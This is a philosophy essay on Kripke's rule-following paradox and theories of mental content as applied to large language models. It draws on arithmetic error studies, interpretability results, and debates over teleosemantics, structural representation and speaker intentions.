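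Newer models with room to reason do much better. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) tested several of them on 31 October 2026 with 100 sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and 120 products of numbers with up to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 of the 220 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Gemini 4 Argon got 207, and all their errors were on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. They got 19, 17 and 9 of the twenty longest sums right, respectively. Gemini failed on eleven of these, eight times because it ran out of its token allowance. The open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed on 18 of them, 17 times for the same reason. Running out of tokens is more like Jones dying before she reaches the last column than like quadding.

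Tools also improve accuracy. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run Python code did far better than the others in Bie and colleagues' test, and its remaining errors came from not using the code or from miscopying the result. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) adds that a model may not use a calculator for a small multiplication and then get it wrong. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), two kinds of network with an external memory tool added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly after training on worked additions of 5-digit numbers. So a neural network's accuracy doesn't always collapse just beyond the training length.

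### Adding badly or following another rule

Most of the errors that Bie and colleagues found were of two kinds. In a misalignment, the model shifts one number sideways before adding. In a close carry error, it carries from a column that adds up to 9 or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. Together these account for 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 63% of GPT-5's and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. This pattern shows that the models neither produce random digits when numbers get long nor switch to a constant answer such as 5.

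But calling these outputs errors assumes that the model was adding. If it shifts 555,555 one place to the left before adding 123,456, it gets 5,679,006, which is the wrong value for x + y but the right value for 10x + y. A network that always shifted the first number this way would give the same outputs whether it was adding badly or computing 10x + y perfectly.

The actual models don't always do this, which seems to favour the first description. Bie and colleagues found that close carry errors occur largely independently, each with some probability p, so a model gets a sum with n risky columns right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1% and n is 20, it succeeds about 82% of the time. "Addition with occasional slips" is much shorter than a list of all the model's outputs, and it predicts new cases better.

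A sceptic can accept all of this and still ask why the shorter description fixes what "+" means. Lewis answered that question by appealing to natural functions, but the experiment gives no new support for his answer. A low error rate doesn't single out addition either. GPT-6.1 Sol got 97 of Mohsenvand's 100 sums right whether "+" means addition or a function that agrees with addition up to 1,000 digits and gives 5 after that.

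An output of "125" for 68 + 57 refutes the claim that a network will output "5", but "+" could still mean quus in that network if "125" was a slip. Any hypothesis about meaning can survive any output if the output can be called an error, so a test of meaning has to start with an independent account of what counts as an error.

Testing a network for longer wouldn't settle which rule it follows. Barman and colleagues consider a learner who assumes that a general statement is true and gives it up at the first counterexample. If the statement is true, the learner is right from the start and never has to revise it. They object that this works only if the words keep the same meaning as the sample grows, which functions like grus call into question.

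### Many explanations of one network

We might find an account of error inside the network by discovering the algorithm it runs. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether there is only one algorithm to discover. They trained a network with two layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Such a network is small enough for a computer to test every possible circuit, meaning every part of the network that leads from the inputs to the output.

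The researchers found 85 circuits that still compute XOR perfectly when the rest of the network is removed. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates that fit the neurons' activations. They found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. These counts exclude the additional ambiguity between AND and OR, which depends on which activations one calls 1 and which 0.

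The same problem arose when the researchers started from algorithms instead of circuits. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". The researchers took two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched their intermediate steps. They tested each match by changing the neurons' activations and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm required. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network.

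The circuit method found more explanations in larger networks, with the median rising from 38 to 910,000 as the layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. Méloux and colleagues point out that their networks are far smaller and simpler than LLMs, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales has to show why.

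Some of this variety may be harmless. A network can contain several circuits that would each do the job alone. That explains the 85 circuits better than it explains the 159 mappings, which passed tests on the whole network. The network also computes XOR under every explanation, so the explanations differ only in how it does so. The result is a problem mainly for anyone who defines a mistake as a departure from the algorithm the network is really running. If several algorithms fit perfectly, a stray activation could be a departure from one and a normal step of another.

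Méloux and colleagues mention the reply that an explanation is good enough if it predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. That standard can satisfy an engineer, but not a physicalist about content who wants the algorithm to determine what a neuron's activity means.

### What finite experiments can certify

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about examining a network's internals. They ask when a finite series of experiments can establish a claim about a mechanism with a fixed risk of error, α. The answer depends on D*, the average information each trial gives for distinguishing the actual mechanism from the most similar one that would make the claim false. If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough. If it is positive, a procedure that is sure to establish the claim needs at least ln(1/α)/D* trials on average. For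 example, with a 5% risk of error and a D* of 0.01, the minimum average is about 300 trials.

One experiment used two networks that can't be told apart by setting the input and reading the output after a fixed delay. Signals travel in loops in one network and only forward in the other. D* is zero for tests of this kind, but recording a single unit inside distinguishes the networks with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

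The same method works on language models. Suppose an experimenter gives a model a question about the capital of France, but replaces the outputs of a few attention heads (components that move information between tokens) with their outputs from a question about Italy. If the model then ranks "Rome" above "Paris", those heads carried the answer. In seven models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues tested 223 claims that a set of heads no larger than a given size is enough, and certified 220. Three models from one family recalled capitals almost perfectly, but one needed exactly two heads and the other two needed exactly three.

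This doesn't conflict with Méloux and colleagues' result, because showing that one pair of heads is enough doesn't rule out other explanations. The certificates concern which token the model prefers, so they would be just as valid if "Rome" meant nothing to the model.

The two networks from He and colleagues differ physically, so one recording can tell them apart. But a network in which "+" means addition and one in which it means a quus-like function could be physically identical, and then no experiment could tell them apart. A physicalist will deny this, because she holds that the physical facts fix what "+" means. But she must say which physical facts make "+" mean addition before experimenters can check whether those facts hold of a given network. The experimenters would then be assuming her theory and testing only how it applies to the network.

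### Whether a general algorithm would answer the sceptic

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that networks sometimes get beyond memorised cases and shallow patterns. They cite "grokking", in which a network that has only memorised its training examples for a long time suddenly begins to solve new ones, usually while becoming simpler inside. When a network finds a compact circuit that connects many facts, they call this principled understanding. Such a circuit for addition might seem to refute the sceptic.

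Mohsenvand's own system, Sketchpad, is close to an ideal case. An ordinary program, the runtime, lays out a sum on a grid and gives a small network one column at a time. The network receives a carry, a top digit and a bottom digit, and outputs their total. The runtime writes this down and moves to the next column, and nothing else passes between steps. The carry is either blank or 1, and each of the other two cells is blank or one of ten digits, so there are only 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 possible inputs. If the network handles all of them correctly, it will handle every column of every sum correctly, however long the sum. Mohsenvand tested the network on these and on the inputs needed for other operations, 2,446 in all, and it answered every one correctly.

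Mohsenvand also proved that no finite set of tests can give this guarantee if each step can read the earlier steps, as it can when an LLM reasons in text. For any such set, one can construct a network that passes every test but fails on some longer run. The network contains a component that pushes towards the wrong answer, but too weakly to change the answer until the run is longer than any of the tests. The network in the proof tracks only two states, but it is otherwise a good model of someone who quadds. Inspecting its internals would reveal the component. This gives some physical sense to Lewis's remark that quadding, unlike adding, involves doing something different when the numbers get big.

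Sketchpad also does better than Jones on the objection from finitude. Guardo worried that giving Jones only more time and paper would not be enough, because her brain might have habitual errors. Sketchpad's network has none on the views it can receive, so we need to imagine only a longer grid, not a bigger network. But the runtime runs on a finite machine, and when that machine runs out of memory and stops, the problem of Stabler's wire returns.

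This result does not answer the objection from error. Mohsenvand checked the network against a table of correct outputs that Mohsenvand had supplied. Suppose someone wrote a table for Smith, who never carries, with 8 instead of 18 for a column of two nines. A network trained on that table could pass the same kind of check, and the same theorem would guarantee that it is exact at adding without carrying, at every length. Any network that processes only one column at a time perfectly matches some table, since it matches the list of its own outputs. The certificate shows that the network conforms to a table, but not that this table is the right standard for it.

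Beckmann and Queloz say that compact circuits exist alongside cruder shortcuts in the same LLM. So even if a circuit implements a general algorithm, a shortcut may produce a different answer. Something then has to make the circuit's answer the correct one, just as something had to favour Jones's sober dispositions over her drunken ones. They suggest that training could do this, because it selects internal states for their effects and so may give them a function that they can fail to perform.

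## Content from causes, selection and structure

The idea that training gives a network's states a function comes from a theory philosophers developed for animals. They turned to it largely because an older, simpler theory, under which a state means whatever reliably causes it, had trouble explaining mistakes.

### What reliably causes a state

If a woman has an identical twin, a photograph of her looks equally like both sisters, but it is a picture only of her. The obvious explanation is that she was in front of the camera. Papic recounts in *The Persistence of Indeterminacy* that Dennis Stampe used this example in 1977 to argue that causes can explain what representations are about.

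Fred Dretske gave the idea a precise form in 1981. On his definition, a signal r carries the information that a source s is F if and only if:

- P(s is F | r, k) = 1, and
- P(s is F | k) < 1,

where k is what the receiver already knows. If Jones knows how snow works and sees fresh footprints in it, she can be certain that somebody has walked past, and without the footprints she couldn't be. The mention of knowledge may look circular in a theory that is supposed to explain belief. Dretske's answer was that one can trace k back to signals that require no prior knowledge. He also excluded lucky correlations, so a thermometer carries no information about a distant room that merely happens to be always at the same temperature.

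Because the probability has to be 1, a signal can't carry false information, but beliefs can be false. Suppose horses usually cause Jones's "horse" thoughts, but on dark nights a cow sometimes causes one. If the thought means whatever causes it, it means "horse or cow on a dark night", and Jones's thought about the cow was true. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. The basic dispositional theory has a similar problem, since it counted Smith's "28" as the correct answer.

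Dretske tried to fix a thought's content during a learning period, when a teacher makes sure that the pupil uses "horse" only for horses. If something else causes the thought later, the thought is an error. Jerry Fodor objected that a cow on a dark night would have caused the thought during the lessons too, if the pupil had seen one. The teacher is also a problem for a physical theory of content, since she already has thoughts about horses.

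Fodor's own theory doesn't need a teacher. Cows cause "horse" thoughts only because horses do, so if horses stopped causing these thoughts, cows would stop too. But horses would go on causing them even if no cow ever did. According to Fodor, the thoughts are about horses because of this one-way dependence. The natural explanation of the dependence is that Jones takes the cow for a horse, which is a fact about content. Fodor can reply that the dependence only has to hold, whatever explains it. But his theory doesn't help with Smith, who never answers "38" to "19 + 19", so there are no correct answers to that sum for the wrong ones to depend on.

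Even an accurate perception has many causes. When Jones sees a strawberry, the causes of her perception include the strawberry, the light it reflects, the signals in her optic nerve, and her parents' meeting in the 1970s. Papic argues that a causal theory has to pick out the strawberry from this list without already relying on what the perception is about.

For a language model, the most reliable cause of the activation that goes with "dog" is the token "dog" in its input. If the nearest cause fixed the content, the activation would be about a word. For it to be about dogs, one has to trace the causes further back, through the people who wrote the training text. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a later summary for the Brains Blog, point out that people also learn about quarks and ancient cities from books, diagrams and testimony. They admit that LLMs differ substantially from biological systems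 in depending completely on such links. Representations of sums are even harder to explain by their causes, because if numbers aren't in space and time, they can't be among those causes.

### Millikan's hoverflies

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps explain why animals with hearts survived and had offspring. Many philosophers of biology think this is why pumping is the heart's function. On this view, a heart that stops pumping has malfunctioned, even though nobody designed it.

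Teleosemantics extends this account to representations. In a simple version, a state means that something is F if selection or learning kept states of that kind because they carried the information that something was F. If the state occurs when nothing is F, the animal has made an error. Cows mistaken for horses are no longer part of the content of "horse" thoughts, because they don't explain why anyone still has those thoughts.

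In 1990 Ruth Millikan used hoverflies to answer Kripke. A male hoverfly who sees a female go by heads for the point where their paths will cross. To do so, he must turn away from her by roughly 180 degrees minus a tenth of the speed, in degrees per second, at which her image crosses his retina. At 300 degrees per second, he must turn by about 150 degrees. Now suppose that no male has ever seen an image cross his retina at between 500 and 510 degrees per second. Then everything male hoverflies have done also fits what Millikan called the quoverfly rule, which is the same except that at those speeds the male stays where he is.

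Millikan answers that males caught females, and so had offspring, because they turned as the ordinary rule requires. The exception in the quoverfly rule contributed nothing to their success, so the explanation is no worse without it. A male who saw a speed of 505 degrees per second and stayed put would be making a mistake, even if no hoverfly had ever seen that speed before.

Selection accounts for error better than dispositions do. A fly with a damaged eye may be disposed to turn the wrong way for the rest of its life, but it is still wrong, because turning that way did not help its ancestors reproduce.

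The answer is less convincing for addition. Natural selection presumably didn't favour addition as such, though Millikan allows that a general capacity for learning can give functions to the skills people acquire with it. The bigger problem is that the quus-like functions differ from addition only at numbers that nobody reaches. Millikan can say that their exceptions explain nothing about anyone's success, but neither do the sums of those numbers. If one drops everything that explains nothing, only a finite function is left, which covers the sums people have actually needed.

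She could reply that good explanations are general. For example, a physicist explains one apple's fall by a law that covers every apple, including those that never fall. That is true, but preferring general rules without exceptions is close to Lewis's appeal to natural functions, which had its own difficulties with mathematics.

### A norm or only a history

Burgess denied that natural selection gives anything a purpose, and Papineau's remark about knuckles suggests that even a real biological function implies nothing about what anyone ought to do. A teleosemanticist can accept both points, because a state's selection history determines which of its later occurrences are successes and which are failures without obliging anyone to do anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this "descriptive normativity", a phrase they borrow from Karen Neander.

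So the standard of correctness is only a history. That needn't matter if Glüer and Wikforss are right that correctness conditions merely sort uses into true and false. But the history must still determine a single way of sorting them, and the best-known example in the literature suggests that it may not.

A frog at the edge of a pond snaps at passing flies. Cells in its retina fire when something small and dark moves across its view, so it also snaps at lead pellets. Here are three contents that the firing might have:

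| Content | A fly passes | An edible beetle passes | A pellet passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a fly | correct | error | error |
| There is frog food | correct | correct | error |
| There is something small, dark and moving | correct | correct | correct |

In the ponds where frogs evolved, most small, dark, moving things were flies, and flies were food, so an ancestral frog that responded to one of these was usually responding to all three.

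Millikan takes the firing to mean "frog food", because that is what the rest of the frog needed to be there in order to benefit from the firing. Neander takes it to mean "something small, dark and moving", because that is what the cells themselves can detect. On Neander's account, a frog that swallows a pellet has perceived it accurately, even though the pellet doesn't nourish it. Millikan's test for hoverflies doesn't help to choose between the two meanings, because flies' appearance and their nourishment both help to explain why frogs survived. Papic concludes that biological functions are a promising way to explain misrepresentation, but that indeterminacy is much harder to get rid of.

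### Matching relations

A map can represent a town because the distances between its marks match the distances between buildings. Structural theories apply this idea to internal states. On these theories, a set of states represents a domain whose members are related to one another as the states are, and each state represents the member it is matched with. Errors are local mismatches, as when an otherwise good map puts a church on the wrong side of the river.

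LLMs seem to have states of this kind. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, Liétard and colleagues predicted the coordinates of cities from the internal representations of several language models with better than chance accuracy, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models. After Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few colour names with their red, green and blue values, it did well at producing the values for other names. Both results would be unlikely if the way the models arrange these words were unrelated to how the cities and colours are arranged.

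But structures match easily. Suppose a network has three states, and some feature of its activity orders them a, b, c.

| Part of the network | One interpretation | Another interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| a | London | Brussels |
| b | Brussels | Berlin |
| c | Berlin | London |
| "before" | is west of | has fewer inhabitants than |

The order of the three cities from west to east is London, Brussels, Berlin, and their order from least to most populous is Brussels, Berlin, London. The network's ordering is accurate on both interpretations, but no state stands for the same city on both.

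The objection doesn't depend on the fact that a familiar relation happens to put the cities in the second order. For any order, we can list the pairs of cities that "before" holds between, and in mathematics such a list counts as a relation. Hilary Putnam argued in 1981 that this works for a whole language. We can shuffle the objects its words refer to in any way, so that "cat" refers to cherries, for example, and reinterpret its predicates to compensate. Every sentence will still be true or false exactly as before. The mathematician Max Newman had raised a related objection to Bertrand Russell in 1928. If all we know about some things is that they stand in some relation or other with a certain structure, we know little more than how many of them there are.

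The adding circuit with two possible labellings was a physical example, since swapping the labels changed which numbers it represented and which function it computed, but none of its voltages.

A structural theory therefore has to restrict which relations count. Requiring natural relations, as Lewis might, would exclude arbitrary lists but probably not population. Adding relations helps more, because a network that also encoded the distances between cities and the borders between countries would be very unlikely to match a population table too. Philosophers such as Nicholas Shea also require that the system use the match. If a robot plans train journeys by going through a, b and c in order, and arrives because of where the cities are, then the cities' locations explain its success, not their populations. This is a good reply, but it depends on what the robot does and what counts as success,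 so structure alone doesn't fix the content.

In one experiment, Patel and Pavlick drew grids in text characters and taught GPT-3 direction words from a few examples. The model could also handle rotated grids, in which the directions keep their relations to one another but each points somewhere new. Because the structure was the same in both versions, the model could learn which way was north only from the examples.

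In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) distinguish a representation's vehicle, the internal state, from its content. They treat structural correspondence as an alternative to theories based on information, and Iwan Williams, the first author, is among the philosophers who have used it to look for content in LLMs. The distinction between vehicle and content suggests a further problem for structural theories, because the vehicles must be identified before they can be matched with anything. When researchers divide a network's activity into "features", the number they get depends on choices they made beforehand, and Williams and colleagues question whether there is one true division to discover. If different divisions suit different research purposes, the contents may vary with those purposes too.

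### Two ways for training to supply a function

Stevan Harnad asked in 1990 how anybody could learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, which defines Chinese words using other Chinese words. He called this the symbol grounding problem. An LLM processes vectors instead of symbols, but if it has been trained only on text, it is just as hard to see how its vectors could be about dogs or rain. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem.

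They think an LLM can solve it without a camera or a body. A state of the model needs to carry information about something in the world, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and training must have kept the state because it carried that information. One can argue fairly easily that the states carry such information, since people who live in the world wrote the training text. Whether training ever selects for anything beyond text is a harder question.

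Their main argument concerns preference training. Suppose raters judge a model's answers only by factual accuracy. Some internal states will survive this training because they help the model give true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. On this account, a model that often gets things wrong can still have states about the world, because what a state is about depends on its function, not on how well it performs that function.

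Jumbly Grindrod objects that preference training is a relatively marginal procedure that adds little to what the model can already do, so it would be odd if meaning depended on it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that whether an output has meaning of its own does not depend on how impressive it is, since simple animals have meaningful states and a complicated system might have none. They seem right about that, but Grindrod's objection also raises the question of how preference training could give states their function when most of those states existed before it. A defender of their view can say that a trait may acquire a new function after it appears, as feathers probably kept animals warm before they helped any of them to fly.

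Their second, more cautious argument is that pre-training on ordinary text prediction can sometimes be enough. Each situation can be described in many ways, so a network can often predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorising descriptions. Their main example is Othello-GPT. Researchers trained this network only to predict the next move in written records of the board game Othello and gave it no information about the board or the rules. They found directions in its activations that correspond to whether a square is "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they altered the activations to flip a disc from "yours" to "mine", the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board.

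This shows that the network uses activations that match the board, but it is less clear that they are about a board. The moves so far completely determine the position, so the same activations also carry information about which moves appear in the record and in what order. Researchers can also produce such records by having a computer pick legal moves at random, in which case there never was a board. One could say that the activations represent a position in an abstract game, but then the explanation of why training kept them has to appeal to an abstract object. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves limit the argument to narrow domains, because games have fixed pieces and exact rules and most text doesn't.

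Since both arguments depend on history, two identical models can differ in content. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this for Swamp LLM, an imagined model that gets its parameters by a freak random process. They hold that its states have no content, because without a history nothing makes some of its outputs successes and others failures. Even a little training afterwards would begin to supply functions. They also imagine a model that has had only pre-training but happens to end up with the same parameters as one that has also had preference training. The first model would have only whatever content pre-training can provide.

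We should expect this result from a theory designed to answer the objection from error, though some people will find it hard to accept because both models would give the same answers to every question. If present parameters were enough to fix content, we would have to find the difference between Smith's mistakes and his correct answers in the present state of his brain, and nobody has managed to do that.

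### Whether borrowed contact with the world is enough

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, argues that teleosemantics doesn't extend to LLMs. (The journal issue is dated 2023, but Cojocariu is responding to a 2025 version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper.) The theory gained its credibility from creatures such as frogs and bees. A frog that strikes at shadows goes hungry, so the things its states are about also determine which frogs survive. Cojocariu says LLMs lack this link. An LLM learns from text rather than from encounters with things, its standard of success comes from the raters' contact with the world, and its training rewards suitable language rather than survival.

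The objection can't rest only on the standard belonging to someone else. A dog that learns to find truffles in return for biscuits depends entirely on what its trainer wants, but the state that makes it dig still seems to be about truffles. However, the dog can smell truffles, and Cojocariu gives more weight to this difference. When a fly crosses a frog's view, it controls the activity of the cells, which stops when the fly goes away. Fires have no such control over the states of a model that has only been given text, and are only among the distant causes of its weights.

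Cojocariu imagines settlers who take an LLM from Earth to Mars. Their use of "heavy" and "outside" soon changes, because gravity is weaker and there is no breathable air outdoors. Until someone trains it on text from Mars, the model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air. Cojocariu concludes that the model's states vary with text about a world, not with the world itself.

However, a person who had learned everything from books on Earth might give the same terrible advice, and it would be terrible because the person's word "outside" would still mean outside. Being out of date about something seems to require having content about it. The example doesn't show that the model has content of its own either, since the settlers could supply the meaning by reading its words as English.

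Cojocariu also argues that matching structure isn't enough. A photograph preserves the look of a cat but, in Cojocariu's view, doesn't refer to the cat. An AI-generated picture can look exactly the same even though no cat was ever photographed, and Cojocariu thinks an LLM is like the generated picture, not the photograph. Stampe thought photographs were among the clearest cases of something being a representation because of a causal connection. Perhaps they disagree only about the word "refer", since a photograph can be of a particular cat without mentioning it as a speaker does. The generated picture isn't of any particular cat, but it still seems to be a picture of a cat. That may be because of the people who look at it, so neither comparison settles whether an LLM's states have content of their own.

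*The Vector Grounding Problem* allows for the dependence on people by holding that a state can keep content it acquired with the help of other minds, even if nobody interprets it now. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) concedes more to Cojocariu. It holds that grounding comes from what people do in the world, and treats any reference that an LLM achieves as derivative, even though training turns it into stable structures that affect the model's output.

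### Truth, approval and likely text

Suppose that preference training has kept some internal state that is active when a model is about to answer "yes" to a factual question. The state could have at least three contents:

- The claim is true.
- The raters would approve of the claim.
- Text of this kind usually continues with "yes".

If raters never made mistakes and writers never repeated falsehoods, the three would occur together as reliably as flies and small dark moving things did in the frogs' environment.

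Raters do make mistakes, and those cases count against the claim that training selects for truth. When raters share a false belief, the model scores higher if its state follows their opinion rather than the truth. So truth can affect preference training only through what the raters think, whereas a fly nourishes a frog whatever anyone believes about flies. This seems to be the best version of Cojocariu's objection, because it doesn't require the model to have experiences or a body.

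Some of the model's states may still be about the facts. Raters' opinions on a huge range of subjects are hard to predict one by one, but most of those opinions are true, so the simplest way to predict them may be to keep track of the facts and then adjust for common errors. A model that did this would have some states that vary with the truth and others that vary with human mistakes, and training would have kept both because of the information they carry.

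Experiments can help settle which states a model has. Williams and colleagues describe work in which researchers could tell from a model's activations whether a statement in its input was true. Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that the methods generalised poorly, and argued that a state counts as a belief only if it drives the model's behaviour as well as carrying information. Later researchers built new sets of statements to address the poor generalisation, and altered the activations to test whether they drive behaviour. Jacqueline Harding has drawn up tests of this kind for representations in general, and argues that one common method can't distinguish the content researchers have in mind from other content that is correlated with it.

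The reward alone doesn't settle what a state is about. In the early 1900s a horse called Clever Hans became famous in Berlin for tapping out the answers to sums with his hoof. His owner rewarded him for right answers, but Hans couldn't add. He stopped tapping when the questioner made a slight, unconscious movement as the right number came up. If the reward settled the matter, whatever made Hans stop would have the function of indicating the sum. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account it indicated that someone had moved, because a state must survive on account of the information it carries, and that was the information that earned Hans the reward. So nobody can work out the content of a model's states from its training objective, even when the objective is accuracy.

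Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that these contents are "alien". A model might track features of the world that matter for prediction or reward but match no human concept. Its state might then mean neither "true" nor "approved", and an error by its own standard might not look like an error to us.

Some kinds of training depend less on opinion. A program can test whether computer code runs, and a robot either picks up the cup or drops it. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention newer systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and movement, so that some states survive because they help to choose actions that work. Much of Cojocariu's objection doesn't apply to these systems. It does apply to a language model that is merely attached to a robot, because the robot's movements played no part in selecting the model's states.

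A program can also check sums. If it rewards a model for "125" and not for "126", the reward doesn't depend on a rater's opinion. But the checker is a finite machine, and its behavior, like that of Stabler's wire, also fits functions other than addition. We say that it checks addition because its programmers meant it to.

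## Speakers' intentions and the linguistic community

The programmers who wrote that checker have finite brains too, so the sceptic can ask what makes them mean addition. In an answer he presented as Wittgenstein's, Kripke concedes that no fact about an individual considered in isolation makes that person mean addition. He then describes when people may say that someone means addition, and what use they have for saying it, rather than looking for such a fact elsewhere.

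### Kripke's appeal to agreement

Jones may say she means addition by "+" if she feels confident she can answer new sums correctly. Other people may say it of her if her answers agree with theirs often enough. They correct her when she slips, but if she kept answering "5" to questions like "68 + 57", they would stop saying she meant addition. Kripke thought this way of talking was useful because people depend on one another's answers. A customer who asks a grocer for five apples expects him to count as she does, and may trust him to add up the bill.

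Kripke warned against turning this into a theory that the right answer is the one most people would give, because that would be the dispositional theory again, applied to a community instead of to Jones. All the people who will ever live can do only finitely many sums, so their combined dispositions also fit quus-like functions. Whole communities also make mistakes. If a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball, the ball costs 5p, but most people say 10p.

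Kripke's version avoids both objections because it doesn't say that agreement makes an answer correct. But it faces a serious problem, because whether a sentence is true depends partly on what it means. If nothing makes it true that Jones means addition, it is hard to see what could make her answer true. The account also assumes that two people's answers can agree, which the sceptic might question too.

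### Admitting a machine to the community

Kripke allowed that Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, can follow rules. When we say that he does, we take him into our community and judge him by our own criteria. So a candidate for rule-following needn't live among us, and it isn't obvious that it has to be human. The most accurate models now give the same answers as we do to many sums hundreds of digits long, and shoppers have relied on tills to add up their bills for decades.

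Agreement and usefulness do not seem to be enough for meaning, since a till has both and hardly anyone says that it means addition. This may be because people treat its failures differently from a person's. They tell a grocer that he has made a mistake and expect him to see it, but they send a till for repair. People also agree on much more than adding. The grocer counts apples, gives change and objects if someone underpays.

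An AI agent that ordered stock, queried invoices and corrected its own errors would share much more of this than a till does. Kripke's account doesn't specify how much would be enough, and it can't, because on that account there is no fact that could make a threshold right or wrong. If people came to say that such a system meant addition, and found this as useful as saying it of one another, there would be no further fact about whether it really did. Any difference between what Jones means and what the machine means would lie in how other people treat them, not in a fact about Jones alone.

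### Borrowing a meaning from other people

Other philosophers assume that a linguistic community's words have content and ask how one speaker comes to share it. They answer that the speaker does so through deference, which means using a word with the meaning it has for others.

Hilary Putnam admitted in 1975 that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. When he said "elm" he still meant elms, because other people could tell the trees apart and he relied on them. In 1979 Tyler Burge described a patient who tells his doctor that the arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the patient accepts this. So his belief was about arthritis, and it was false. Burge also imagined a community in which "arthritis" covers some pains in the thigh. If the same man had grown up there, with the same bodily history and internal states, his word would have meant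 something else and he would have been right.

Kripke had already given a similar account of names. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* repeats his example of a speaker whose only information about Einstein is the false claim that he invented the atomic bomb. The speaker still refers to Einstein, because the name reached the speaker through a chain of other people that goes back to Einstein. Kripke added the condition that a speaker who learns a name must intend to use it for whatever the previous speaker used it for. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition.

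Mandelkern and Linzen apply such accounts to language models. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss a version of their example in which Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. Her claim is false, because Gödel proved it, but it is still about Peano, even though she knows nothing else about him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that an LLM's training text likewise consists of words with a history of meaningful use, so "Peano" in its output can refer to Peano.

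Deference only passes content on, however. Kripke's sceptic can ask what gave "Peano" or "plus" its content for the people who already used it.

### Whether words need intentions behind them

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a history of use is enough. They argue as follows:

1. An LLM's outputs have literal meanings only if the LLM has intentions of certain kinds.
2. LLMs cannot plausibly have intentions of those kinds.
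3. So the outputs of LLMs are meaningless.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their case for premise 1 with ambiguity. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat and assumes she is talking about one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most of us would still judge that she said something false. If so, her intention settled which sense "bat" had. They argue similarly about pronouns, using the example "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", which leaves open who was wearing the glasses and whose they were.

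They then extend the premise to all words. "Boot" means footwear in Canada but can mean the luggage space of a car in Britain, so something has to determine which variety of English a speaker is using. In principle, any string of marks could belong to infinitely many languages. The intentions needn't be conscious. Sita implicitly intends to talk about the mammal if her concept of that mammal leads her to say "bat".

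They support premise 2 by pointing to how LLMs work. Tokens often don't match units of meaning, and the letters "bat" get the same vector whether they mean the animal or the club. The same kind of network could have learned to predict sequences of amino acids instead of text. So they doubt that anything in the model registers that its vectors stand for words.

The point about "bat" holds only for the first step of processing. Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that a transformer (the kind of network behind LLMs) starts with one fixed vector for a word and then replaces it with vectors that depend on the surrounding text. If one of these later vectors leads a model to output "bat" in answer to a question about flying mammals, it seems to do much of what Sita's concept does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that the vector could stand for many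 different things. But the sceptic says the same about Sita's concepts, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye would need to explain why the objection doesn't apply to hers too.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer the appeal to deference by returning to Kripke's condition. On their view, Lucy refers to Peano because she acquired a concept of him from the website, and that concept explains her use of the name. If she later gave the name to an aardvark, she would need a new concept. Mandelkern and Linzen had allowed that speakers might need some intention, but only a slight one, such as the intention to be part of a linguistic community, and they saw no clear argument that LLMs lack it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that such a general intention wouldn't settle which sense of "bat" a speaker was using.

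They must then explain how people can learn things from chatbots. They say that readers give a chatbot's output "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker produced it. Suppose someone asks whether any mammals can fly, and the chatbot outputs "A bat can." The reader takes "bat" to stand for the animal because that makes the answer relevant and true. On their view, she may learn something from the answer even though nothing settled what "bat" meant.

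Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a language, English\*, that has the grammar of English but very different meanings. An LLM trained on English\* text with the same statistics would plausibly end up with the same weights and outputs. They argue from this that LLMs aren't sensitive to whether text is intelligible. But it doesn't show that the outputs are meaningless. A photocopier would also make the same marks whether a book was in English or English\*, and they accept that photocopies usually have meaning. Burge's patient also has the same internal states in both communities.

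### Slips of the tongue

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, agree that chatbots probably lack communicative intentions, but they reject premise 1 for people as well as machines. Suppose a quiz contestant intends to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but, by a slip, says "rats". She loses the point because she said something false. The word "rats" kept its usual meaning, although she never intended to use it. Similarly, suppose a doctor means to text his child "Don't forget the test at 4pm" but sends the message to a nurse. If the nurse then tests a patient, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions.

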